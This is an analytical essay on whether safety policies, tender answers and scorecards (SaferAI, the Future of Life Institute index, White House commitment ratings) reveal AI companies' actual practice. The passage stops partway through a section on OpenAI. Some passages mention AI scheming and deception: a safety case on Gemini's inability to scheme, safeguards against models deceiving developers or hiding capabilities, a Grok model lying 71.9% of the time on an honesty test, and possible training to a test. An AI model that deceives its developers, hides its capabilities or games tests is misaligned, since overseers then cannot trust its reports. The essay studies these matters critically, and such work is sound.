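# Can buyers tell real safety practice from the right vocabulary in written claims?

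## What a written safety claim can tell its reader

A written safety claim is any text in which an organisation states what it does, or will do, about safety, such as a policy, tender answer, security questionnaire, annual report or certificate. Purchasing offices, investors and regulators rely on these texts because they can seldom watch the work itself. An organisation's practice is that work as inspections, measurements, incidents or internal records would show it. Buyers want to know how much they can learn about that practice from the text.

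*Beware safety-washing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defines safety-washing as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe, or that a company gives safety a priority it does not give. A company's claims can also fail to match its practice without any plan to deceive. For example, a bid writer might learn that evaluators give marks for "independent red-teaming" (paying outsiders to attack a system and look for faults) and put the phrase into every bid without asking the engineers whether it is true. This is vocabulary gaming, which means using the words a reader or scoring scheme rewards without the practice those words describe.

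### Adequate, carried out, checkable

Suppose an AI company writes, "We test every model for dangerous capabilities before release." A reader can ask whether tests of that kind would be enough, whether the company runs them, and whether anyone outside the company could check. Answering yes to one question settles little about the others. For example, a company can run all the tests it describes even if those tests are useless.

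Skilled readers can partly judge from the text alone whether a safety argument is adequate. Google DeepMind published a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use) for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model lacked the ability to do severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developers never intended. Six outsiders each spent about a day a week for three months on a review, which they describe in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). One premise was that such harm requires the stealth of a top human operator. The reviewers responded with two accidents that involved no stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in August 2012 bad code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in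 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Accidents are an imperfect match for a model that schemes, but these show that one bad change, accepted under ordinary oversight, can be enough to cause severe harm.

The reviewers could not establish what DeepMind counted as severe harm, which teams inside Google would use the model, or whether the safety case played any part in the decision to deploy it. They thought this document was unusually explicit for the industry, so readers will learn less from most public claims.

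Finding out whether a company keeps its promises requires a different kind of inquiry from reading them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes that outsiders check whether an AI developer follows its own safety framework, the document that sets out how it will identify, assess and limit catastrophic risks from its models. The paper's prediction that reviews would increase compliance relies on a 2005 finding that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, which is weak evidence about AI developers. A clean review also would not show that the framework is adequate, because a developer can comply fully with a weak one.

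### Cheap talk

Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, describes cheap talk as costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication. Many sentences in safety policies fit this description because they are as easy to write when false as when true, no contract enforces them, and no outsider can check them.

Written safety claims may still be informative. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) imagine a firm, Rayco, deciding whether to give Sally a demanding or an undemanding job. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, while Rayco considers the two equally likely. If she would enjoy the demanding job with high ability but be miserable in it with low ability, she tells the truth and Rayco believes her, because a lie would land her in the wrong job.

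Suppose instead that the demanding job pays better, so that Sally wants it whatever her ability. In Farrell and Rabin's payoffs, she gets 2 from the demanding job, while the undemanding job gives her 1 if her ability is low and 0 if it is high. Sally now says "my ability is high" whether or not it is true, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim. Rayco earns 1 from an able Sally in the demanding job, 3 from a less able Sally in the undemanding one, and nothing from a mismatch. If both types are equally likely, it does best to offer everyone the undemanding job. The able Sally is then worse off than if Rayco had known her ability, even though she told the truth, while the less able Sally gets the same job either way.

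A vendor bidding for a contract wants the award whether or not it has the safety practice, much like Sally, the job applicant in Farrell and Rabin's example who wants the better-paid job regardless of her ability. Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT lecture slides, shows that if the sender always wants the receiver to say yes, messages carry no information in any equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour that neither side gains by abandoning alone). Messages can carry some information when the conflict of interest is milder. Farrell and Rabin also describe a Sally who would like the employer, Rayco, to overrate her a little but dreads a job she cannot handle. Rayco can believe her rough statements, though not precise ones. A vendor may be in a similar position if it will have to deliver what it describes under a contract with a penalty clause.

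*Demystifying Cheap Sustainability Talks* (2025) extends the optimistic case to claims that cost nothing to make and that nobody can verify. In its model, investors are unsure about both a firm's cash flow and its sustainability, and firms talk about sustainability more readily when cash flow is weak. Investors who know this treat such talk as a sign of both sustainability, which raises the share price, and weak cash flow, which lowers it. When the two effects cancel out, a firm gains nothing by making the claim falsely. In transcripts of US earnings calls, one standard deviation more sustainability talk went with about 10% lower earnings growth over two years, which fits the model's link between such talk and weak finances. The evidence that such talk also signals sustainability is weaker, because the study had no direct measure of sustainability. It instead used changes in the holdings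 of institutional investors from environmentally strict countries, which reflect what those investors believed and not whether they were right.

### Costly signals, and what cheap copying does to them

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked out when an observable act can separate the good from the bad. In his example, an employer cannot tell apart two groups of workers, one worth 1 to the employer and the other worth 2. Getting y units of education costs a less productive worker y and a more productive worker y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers skip education if 1 > 2 − y*, so y* must be above 1. More productive workers get y* units if 2 − y*/2 > 1, so y* must be below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts everyone correctly, even though education in this example does not make anyone more productive.

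If the cost is then halved for the less productive group as well, they stay out only if y* exceeds 2, while the others study only if it is below 2, so no value of y* separates the two groups. The signal still has a cost, but it no longer sorts the workers because the cost is the same for both groups. Stafford, in *When trusted signals collapse*, takes the same rule from evolutionary theory, where a signal stays reliable only if it costs fakers more than it costs the honest. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001) gives a corporate example, in which managers pay dividends, and accept the extra tax, to show that profits are high.

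Detail in a written safety claim probably used to help buyers tell real safety practice from the right vocabulary. A firm that rehearses its response to incidents can write up its last rehearsal in an afternoon, including the date, who attended and what went wrong. A firm that never rehearses has to invent those details, which AI writing tools now make easy.

Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, models how AI affects job applications. An employer can learn from an application letter only to the extent that weaker applicants find it hard to imitate. The model therefore distinguishes text from "hard" evidence, such as a supervised work trial, for which AI is a poor substitute. Even when the employer can still tell applicants apart, the stronger ones may have to produce far more to prove themselves, and the extra effort can outweigh what AI saves them. In some versions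 of the model, requiring a higher minimum of hard evidence leads the AI provider to sell to weaker applicants instead of stronger ones, and the employer ends up knowing less.

Experiments show that AI writing tools can make it harder to judge expertise from text, though they sometimes make it easier. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026), job candidates and entrepreneurs wrote pitches with and without ChatGPT, and evaluators judged the writers' expertise, which the researchers already knew. Access to ChatGPT raised the evaluators' errors by 4–9% and their demand for costlier evidence, such as background investigations, by about 6–9%. Among writers from non-English-speaking countries, however, ChatGPT helped experts more than non-experts, and evaluators became more accurate. Spence's condition applies here too, since the tool makes pitches less informative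 when it helps non-experts more than experts. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) found a much more harmful effect in a real market for freelance coding.

### One hundred vendors

An invented example shows how much of its value as evidence a phrase can lose. Of 100 vendors bidding for a contract, 30 rehearse their response to incidents and 70 do not. The buyer looks for the phrase "regular incident exercises". At first, 90% of the vendors with the practice and 30% of those without it use the phrase. Later, after all the vendors have read the scoring guide and bought a writing tool, 95% of those with the practice and 90% of those without it use the phrase.

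| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors with the practice who use the phrase | 27 of 30 | 28.5 of 30 |
| Vendors without it who use the phrase | 21 of 70 | 63 of 70 |
| All vendors who use the phrase | 48 | 91.5 |
| Chance that a vendor using the phrase has the practice | 56% | 31% |

(The counts include half vendors because they are averages.) Before reading any claims, the buyer knew that 30% of bidders had the practice. Seeing the phrase in a vendor's claim used to raise the chance that the vendor had the practice to 56%, but now raises it only to 31%. How much the phrase raises that chance depends on how much more often vendors with the practice use it than vendors without it. When 90% of vendors with the practice and 30% of those without it used the phrase, the first group was three times as likely to use it. Now the shares are 95% and 90%, so the two groups are almost equally likely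 to use it. Honest vendors did nothing wrong, and slightly more of them use the phrase than before.

Almost twice as many bids mention exercises after the change, which looks like good news to a buyer. Omitting the phrase is still evidence against a vendor, since only 18% of those who omit it have the practice. But only 8 or 9 bidders now omit it, down from 52, so the omission no longer helps the buyer rule out many vendors. Suppose the buyer asked instead for the dated record of the last exercise, and 80% of vendors with the practice could supply one, compared with 10% of the rest. A vendor who supplied the record would then have a 77% chance of having the practice, though some honest firms with poor filing would be unable to supply one.

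### Why agreement among scorers proves little

Buyers often score the claims they read, and those scores can lack reliability or validity. Reliability is how closely different scorers agree, whether or not they are right, and validity is how closely the score tracks what it is meant to measure. If ten evaluators all award a mark for "regular incident exercises", they will agree on every bid in the table, but in the "after" column they will be wrong about more than two-thirds of the vendors who receive the mark.

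Experts do not always rate the same text consistently with one another. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), experts rated the safety of AI responses on mental health using a five-point scale. One expert gave 170 responses a 4 for boundaries and disclaimers, and another gave 163 of those same responses a 2. Each expert applied a consistent standard, but the standards differed, so an average of 3 would have reflected neither expert's view.

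AI judges, which some organisations now use to score text in bulk, have the opposite problem of agreeing too easily. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine of them on items with known answers. All nine were wrong on the same 51 items, about 5% of the total, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The usual correction divides the number of judges, n, by 1 + (n − 1)r, where r is the average correlation between their errors. With r at 0.391, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation of 0.206 among ten judges, but even their unanimous verdicts provided only as much evidence as about 3.5 independent judges would. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) studied rubric scoring, which is closer to what a tender evaluator does, and found that machine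 judges agreed with each other more than with the reference labels.

Human panels can drift the same way. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposes that experts score the frameworks, compare their reasons in a workshop, and then score again. It warns that participants may move towards the views of the most prominent experts instead of the strongest arguments. Both problems could affect public scorecards of AI companies' frameworks.

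### What procurers, investors and regulators do with the text

The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, asks AI vendors to fill in a FactSheet of 23 open questions. For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored 39 completed sheets and interviewed 19 vendors and officials. Twenty-two sheets got the lowest mark on training data. Twenty-one reported no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a metric without giving a number. Some answers were thin because vendors feared that competitors would obtain the sheets through public-records requests. Many vendors also build on other companies' models and cannot see the training data. The Coalition's own review mainly checked whether vendors had completed the sheet, and agencies relied on security certificates instead. The officials who read the sheets may also have little say in what gets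 bought. In *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees in seven cities and found that decades-old purchasing rules and habits determine which AI a city buys and who holds power over it.

If a vendor's claim turns out to be false, the buyer's main recourse is the contract, provided it includes the claim. The buyer can then withhold payment, terminate the contract or sue for breach. A claim made only in a brochure is much harder to enforce.

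Investors decide whether to hold a company's shares and at what price. They can sell and sometimes sue. But a US securities-fraud suit requires a material misstatement that the company made knowingly or recklessly, and courts tend to dismiss vague statements of aspiration as puffery. Vague wording therefore protects the company, because it is hard to disprove and hard to sue over.

Regulators decide whether to permit, investigate or punish. Where a statute gives them the power, they can demand internal records and fine a company for false ones, so they are the best placed of the three. They can do much less with voluntary promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on their 2023 commitments and called for clearer definitions and public verification.

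All these remedies depend on someone finding out that a claim is false, which is why there is interest in outside audits. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) recommends that procurers and investors use third-party audits to verify what companies say about themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites research from several industries in which audits made organisations' claims more credible to readers, though this doesn't show that the claims were accurate.

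### Has anyone tested the readers?

Researchers could test buyers directly by collecting safety claims from AI companies whose practices are known, removing the names, asking buyers which claims reflect real safety practice, and counting the mistakes. No published experiment seems to have done this.

The closest studies measure how people react to claims, not whether they can spot false ones. *AI-washing* (2025) assigned 401 US respondents to one of four versions of a story, varying whether a firm said it used AI and whether it did, and measured their moral judgment of the firm. Studies of trust labels measure trust, so a label that raised trust in a bad product would count as a success. Their results also conflict. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites one study in which labels raised users' trust in AI and another that found no such effect. *Formal verification for robo-advisors*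 (2025), on automated investment advice, also cites work in which AI certification labels made no difference.

Cowgill and colleagues have the right design for this question, because they knew each writer's true expertise and could check the evaluators' guesses against it. Their design is hard to repeat with AI safety claims while companies keep most of their practice private. Most of the usable evidence about readers comes from other fields, such as freelance hiring and defence contracting, where someone later measured what the text had described.

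## Scorecards of AI companies' safety frameworks

Several groups now score AI companies on what they write about safety. A buyer without time to read a dozen policies can look up a percentage or letter grade instead. How much buyers can learn about a company's practice from its score depends on what evidence the scorers used and how they treated companies that had published nothing on a given point.

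### How SaferAI marks a framework

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies for SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. They left out research papers and model cards (documents that developers publish about individual models) because a framework commits a company to continuing work, while a paper may describe something the company did only once. For example, Anthropic wrote in 2022 about open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for dangers that nobody has listed in advance. If its framework doesn't mention the practice, a scorer can't tell whether Anthropic still does it.

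SaferAI took its 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It sorted them under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Within each heading, SaferAI gives more weight to the criteria it considers more important. Each criterion gets a mark of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A company gets 0% if its framework never mentions the criterion's subject, and 50% if it describes a structured approach with important gaps. Two researchers divided up the first round of marking, and two others checked all the marks for consistency. The team published a quotation, a reason and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 marks.

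One criterion asks whether a company has described, at least in words, the most harm it is willing to risk in each area. A number of deaths would do, and so would a scenario. Three companies fared very differently:

| Company | What its framework offers | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | A list of catastrophic outcomes to prevent in each risk area, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud | 75% |
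| xAI | A threshold for misuse (more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage), but none for losing control of a model | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | A reference to "heightened risk of severe harm", with no definition of those terms | 10% |

Anyone who disagrees with these marks can look up the passages and dispute the scoring. But the marks only measure how clearly each company wrote about its limit, so Meta would get the same 75% whether or not that limit had ever led it to hold back a model.

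Discretionary language, such as "may consider" instead of "will", lowers a company's mark. The size of the reduction varies, so companies can get the same percentage for quite different promises. For example, OpenAI and xAI both got 50% on a criterion about stopping development when safeguards fall short. OpenAI commits to "halt further development", though this doesn't cover withdrawing a model that is already in use. xAI writes that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system".

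Overall scores run from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. SaferAI also calculated that a company matching the best mark any of the twelve achieved on each criterion would score 51% (the "peer ceiling").

### What wording alone can earn

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they check whether a commitment is present, not whether it is good. A company could set its danger thresholds too high to catch anything, or hire auditors who lack independence, and still earn marks for having both. The scorers also can't see whether a company follows its framework, so a careful company with a terse framework may score below a careless one with a detailed framework.

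The marks for security measures show how large this effect could be. Amazon got the highest mark, 74%, after writing nearly three pages of specifics, such as the names of its encryption standards. Meta got 10%. One of the world's largest internet companies is unlikely to take almost no security measures, so the mark probably reflects how little Meta wrote about them.

SaferAI treats the peer ceiling as a sign that higher scores are feasible, since some company has already made each of the commitments behind it. However, a company could also reach that ceiling by copying. If a firm with the median score of 18% pasted the best-marked passage for every criterion into its own framework, its score would rise to about 51% without any change in its work. The published reasons and suggested improvements would give it an unusually complete guide to this kind of vocabulary gaming, though they would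 also help a company that wanted to improve its practice. Nobody has shown that a company has gamed its score this way.

G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. SaferAI discloses that it helped to write G42's framework. Its specialists in risk management may well have improved the company's plans, and the disclosure doesn't mean that the scorers favoured G42. But a framework written with help from the people who set the criteria should do well on them either way, so G42's place is poor evidence of its practice.

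*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* proposes grading frameworks from A to F on seven criteria, some of which require graders to consider more than the text. One is how likely the company is to comply with its own commitments. Others cover how hard the commitments are to meet and whether the staff who carry them out have the power to do so. The grading could be done through surveys, workshops or audits, but only auditors would see confidential information and talk to key staff, so other graders would have to guess at compliance from outside. Stelling and colleagues expect frameworks that score well on their 65 criteria to score well on rubrics like this one too. That seems plausible for criteria such as transparency, but much less so for compliance, which they didn't measure.

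### Why silence scores zero

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* covers 16 companies that signed up to eight commitments in 2023 and 2024. The researchers broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators so that a scorer could settle each one from the documents at hand. For example, one commitment was to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. It became three indicators: secure storage, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which staff have access.

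The researchers used only documents that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, excluding leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They gave 1 if the documents showed that a company had met the indicator, and 0 otherwise. A zero can therefore mean that the company does nothing, that it does the work without describing it, or that it describes the work in too little detail. Salesforce, for example, reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got 0 for internal red-teaming, because nothing showed that the exercises covered the required risks. Nvidia sells security services to clients but got 0 for protecting its own model weights, because it doesn't clearly disclose that it uses such protections when training its own models.

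Only one of the eight commitments included a promise to report publicly, so a silent company may have kept the other seven. The researchers defend their rule by arguing that the commitments were public and prominent, and that companies can raise their scores by publishing more. Another reason for the rule is that if scorers gave silent companies the benefit of the doubt, a company with poor practices would do best to publish nothing.

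The rule works worst for model weights, because the researchers concede that a company could weaken its defences by describing them in full. The average for this commitment is 17% in the paper's abstract but 22.9% in its results. The gap seems to come from Palantir, which got full marks by default because, as far as the researchers know, it doesn't develop frontier models. The average across all 16 companies is 22.9% with Palantir at 100% and 16.7% with it at 0%. Leaving Palantir out gives 17.8%. The average is low on any of these counts, but it measures disclosure, so a buyer can't infer from it that most of these companies leave their models unprotected.

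Default marks also inflate the best result. Companies averaged 92% for watermarking and similar ways of tracing AI-generated audio and images, but half of them got full marks by default because they don't make models that produce either. The other half averaged 84%.

Companies scored an average of 53% across all 30 indicators, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partners with two child-safety organisations, even though, as the researchers note, end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers credited any constructive step that met a minimum standard because the wording of the commitment ("protecting children") was too vague to support a stricter test.

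Even with yes-or-no indicators, two researchers who separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator agreed on only 363, or 75.6%. If each had said yes at random 53% of the time, they would have agreed on about half the pairs by chance, since 0.53² + 0.47² ≈ 0.50. Their actual agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect agreement ((0.756 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.51). The team discussed each disagreement and settled on a final score, so the published table looks more certain than the first readings were.

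### Seven reviewers and a survey

Unlike the SaferAI and White House scores, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also uses evidence that the companies didn't write. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published this edition in July 2026. The index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, one of which is safety frameworks. Another domain, current harms, includes lawsuits, press reports and benchmarks (standard tests of how models behave).

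Seven experts gave letter grades in the domains they knew about. Each decided how much each indicator should count, so two reviewers could weigh the same facts quite differently. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then averaged the domains. No company did better than a C+ overall. Individual grades are confidential, so a reader can't tell whether a C means the reviewers agreed or split between A and F.

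The institute also sent the companies a survey of 35 questions about matters they seldom publish, such as how they handle whistleblowers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai replied, and the other four did not. The answers are self-attestations, meaning that the companies are describing their own conduct. The institute writes that it can't verify companies' claims and "must assume official reports are truthful", which it calls a significant limitation. Some disclosures are believable anyway because a company has little reason to make up something unflattering. OpenAI, for instance, indicated that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use".

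The institute nevertheless concludes that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". It can conclude this without seeing inside the companies, because public sources can contradict each other. But the contradictions it cites are mostly about politics. Its reviewers contrasted the public messages of Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, with Google's conduct on policy, which one reviewer called "largely uncooperative". They criticised OpenAI for opposing SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and for changing its position on an Illinois bill within a month. At xAI, they saw a gap between Elon Musk's personal support for an earlier California bill and the company's near-silence on most policy questions.

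These examples suggest that leaders' speeches are a poor guide to lobbying. They are much weaker evidence of whether a company runs the safety tests it describes, since a company could oppose a safety law and still run them all. The index has better evidence on whistleblowing, where reviewers could compare written policies with reported events. They judged Meta's policy reasonable on paper but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and for other cases of suppressing dissent. They also found mismatches at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba, though some of these rest on allegations. The reviewers objected that four leading companies had weakened earlier pledges to pause development. This evidence makes the institute's conclusion plausible, but the institute didn't count how many commitments companies kept or broke.

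The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), reported a "persistent gap" between published frameworks and actual practices. Its examples included the lack of independent oversight and of measurable thresholds. The frameworks themselves largely leave these out, so the examples show that the frameworks fall short of a standard more than they show that companies fail to follow them.

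eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the grades also don't certify how safely any one model performs in use, and suggests that they are better for comparing how vendors govern themselves. That is fair, as long as buyers remember how much of the evidence about governance came from the vendors.

### Meta against Google DeepMind

Scorecards that use different evidence can rank the same companies differently. AI Lab Watch (2025), a website by Zach Stein-Perlman, scored seven companies on their safety work in general. The table compares AI Lab Watch's July 2025 scores with SaferAI's and the institute's for the five companies that all three cover.

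| Company | Stelling and colleagues | AI Lab Watch | Future of Life Institute, overall (out of 4.3) | Future of Life Institute, frameworks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 27% | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | 17% | 2.28 | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | 5% | 1.32 | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 2.01 | C |
| xAI | 16% | 3% | 0.65 | D |

SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch puts it 16 points behind. Nearly half of the 16-point gap comes from risk assessment, which makes up 27% of AI Lab Watch's overall score. Google DeepMind scored 29% in that category and Meta scored 1%. About another quarter of the gap comes from support for safety research. SaferAI ignores such work unless the company has committed to it in its framework. Agencies that rate companies' environmental and social conduct also disagree, partly because they measure different things.

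Stelling and colleagues attribute the reversal to Meta's framework containing more explicit commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Other scorecards give credit for research and model cards, so they say the rankings "complement rather than contradict each other".

The explanation is reasonable but may be incomplete. The institute's reviewers also graded frameworks as a separate domain, using SaferAI's indicators, and they too put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta. Both companies issued new frameworks in April 2026, and the published grades don't show whether the text had changed or the reviewers judged similar text differently.

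SaferAI's one-point gap also depends on weighting the four headings equally. Meta leads on three of them, and Google DeepMind leads on the fourth, risk treatment, by 27% to 20%. If risk treatment counted for 40% of the total and the other three for 20% each, Google DeepMind would lead by 21.6% to 21.0%. Equal weights are a sensible default, but nobody has shown that they match each heading's contribution to safety. A buyer should treat the two companies as tied on this measure.

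### What agreement between scorecards is worth

Apart from that swap, SaferAI and the institute rank the five companies identically. Spearman's rank correlation puts a number on this. It takes the difference d between each company's two ranks, squares the differences and adds them up, and compares the total with the number of companies, n:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1)

A Spearman rank correlation (ρ) of 1 means that two rankings have the same order, and −1 means the reverse order. SaferAI ranks Meta third and Google DeepMind fourth, and the institute swaps them. Each differs by one place and the other three companies' ranks match, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Only five of the 120 possible orders of five companies match SaferAI's at least this closely, so a random order would do so about 4% of the time.

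However, the comparison mixes dates: SaferAI finished its marking before Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, while the institute collected evidence until June 2026. (SaferAI has since updated its ratings, most recently in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.) The institute's winter 2025 edition is closer in time to SaferAI's marks. It ranked xAI fourth and Meta sixth overall, which puts Meta last among these five companies. Σd² is then 6 and ρ falls to 0.7. A correlation at least that high would occur by chance about 12% of the time. Neither figure deserves much weight, because with only five companies a couple of swaps make a large difference.

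Even a perfect correlation would show reliability, not validity, because scorers who read the same public documents can all be wrong in the same way. If the top-ranked company had invented its test results and no journalist had found out, both scorecards would still rank it first. The two scorecards also aren't fully independent. SaferAI gave the institute the evidence behind its own assessment, and the institute used it in its frameworks domain, although its reviewers did their own grading. In another domain, the institute used AI Lab Watch's record of safety research.

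Testing whether the scores are valid would require comparing them with a measure of practice, such as inspections of all five companies under the same rules. No such measure is public. A few outside bodies, such as the evaluation group METR, have seen some internal evidence, but not enough to check a ranking.

The index allows one rough check on written frameworks, because its grades for current harms rest partly on benchmarks and incidents. The five companies with published frameworks rank in the same order for safety frameworks and current harms, except that OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie on current harms. Across all nine companies, the rank correlation between the two sets of grades is about 0.74. This is some evidence that better frameworks go with better conduct. But Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have no published framework, each got a C- for current harms, ahead of Meta (D-) and xAI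 (F), which both have one.

The check is weak for two reasons. First, the reviewers knew which company they were grading, and some may have graded both domains, so a good opinion of a company could have raised both marks. Second, current harms involve matters such as user privacy and chatbots that allegedly encouraged self-harm, while frameworks mostly address catastrophes that haven't happened, so a company could handle one kind of risk well and the other badly.

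### The case for marking down vague promises

Scorers have good reason to penalise discretionary language even when they know nothing about a company's practice. Stelling and colleagues see a framework as a way for a company to say in advance what it will do about a danger, so that its staff, regulators and the public can object in time. If the company writes that it "may" add safeguards "as appropriate", nobody can predict what it will do, judge whether that would be enough, or later show that it broke its word. A low mark for such wording correctly reflects how little a reader can check, whatever the company does in private.

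Precise wording also lets outsiders see when a company weakens a commitment, for example by raising its stated limit on acceptable harm. The researchers who scored the White House commitments similarly recommended, after trying to mark promises like "advancing privacy", that future commitments specify both a goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it.

The law may give this argument more force. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework. A firm promise could then become a costly signal, because a company that expects to break it would expect to pay more in fines than one that expects to keep it. A company that copied the best passages from its competitors' frameworks could be fined for breaking the promises in them. But $1 million is little money for the largest developers, and it is still legally unclear what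 counts as a violation.

The same fines give honest companies a reason to write vaguely. Methods for testing and controlling AI models change quickly, so a well-intentioned company may not know which safeguard it will need in a year. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be a practical response to this uncertainty. They also note that audits could hold a company to account without firm public promises, and on some criteria they give marks for planning outside checks. The company still earns those marks for what it wrote, regardless of what the auditor later finds.

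## AI companies' commitments when they came due

Some of the promises that scorecards grade have a due date or a trigger. Once the date passes or the trigger occurs, outsiders can compare the promise with what they can see of the company's actions. If the two don't match, the company may have broken the promise (a breach), it may argue that the promise never covered the case (a reinterpretation), or it may have changed the text beforehand (a revision).

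The Midas Project, a watchdog group, runs a public dashboard called Watchtower that logs changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. The group made many of the accusations described below. Because it looks for failures, its log can't show how often companies keep their commitments.

### Publishing a framework

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined them later. The frameworks were due in February 2025. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and the other eight were ten months late. The twelve include Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

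Some companies had little left to do because they had already published safety frameworks when they promised to, the first in September 2023. A company could also keep the promise with a poor document. By the deadline, xAI had only a draft, which Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes as mostly placeholders. xAI published a fuller version in August 2025, six months late.

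A buyer can check this promise in minutes, since a company has either published a framework or it hasn't. A missing framework is a breach unless the signatory can argue that it builds no models powerful enough to need one. The French developer Mistral signed in Seoul but is not among METR's twelve. In July 2026, after the Future of Life Institute's index gave it a failing grade, it offered a different defence. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral said that customers can download its models and build in whatever safety controls they need. This doesn't explain why Mistral promised a framework, though it may be a reasonable view of who should control the risk.

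### xAI's test results and its 50% limit

The Seoul signatories also promised to disclose what their models can do and to be open about their risk assessments. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, the report in which developers usually publish such results. xAI did not answer when Nolan asked whether a card existed (*Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, 2025). Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, denied that the company had skipped testing. He said it had run "dangerous capability evals" but had not given details of the results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at its competitor Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless" and wondered whether xAI had run the tests properly.

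If Hendrycks was right, xAI ran at least some safety tests without publishing a card, and a buyer who took the missing card to mean there were no tests would have been wrong. This is the reverse of a company using safety vocabulary without doing the work. Still, no outsider could judge how good the tests were.

Whether xAI broke its promise is less clear than the headlines suggested. The Seoul text set no deadline for sharing results on a particular model, and it let companies withhold commercially sensitive details. xAI published a Grok 4 card the following month, which was late by industry custom but arguably didn't breach the text it had signed. It published its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) in April, but Forkast, a trade publication, reported that the company (by then called SpaceXAI) released Grok 4.5 in July without a card. A careful reader in 2024 could have seen that the text left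 the timing open, but not which companies would take advantage of that.

xAI made a much more exact promise in the framework it published in August 2025. By Gallagher's account, the company would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of models' honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with such models, because they carry out tasks on their own.

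On its face this was a breach, since 71.9 is above the limit of 50, but xAI defended it by reinterpreting which models the limit covered. Careful readers of the framework could have noticed that xAI introduced its thresholds and procedures as ones it "may utilize", which made the precise numbers a much weaker commitment.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. This could mean that the limit worked and xAI improved the model until it passed. It could also mean that xAI trained the model to do well on the test, and the score alone can't distinguish the two.

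### OpenAI and the missing safeguards

OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards for models that reach a "High" level of cybersecurity risk. Some of these are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it was "activating the associated safeguards", although it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold.

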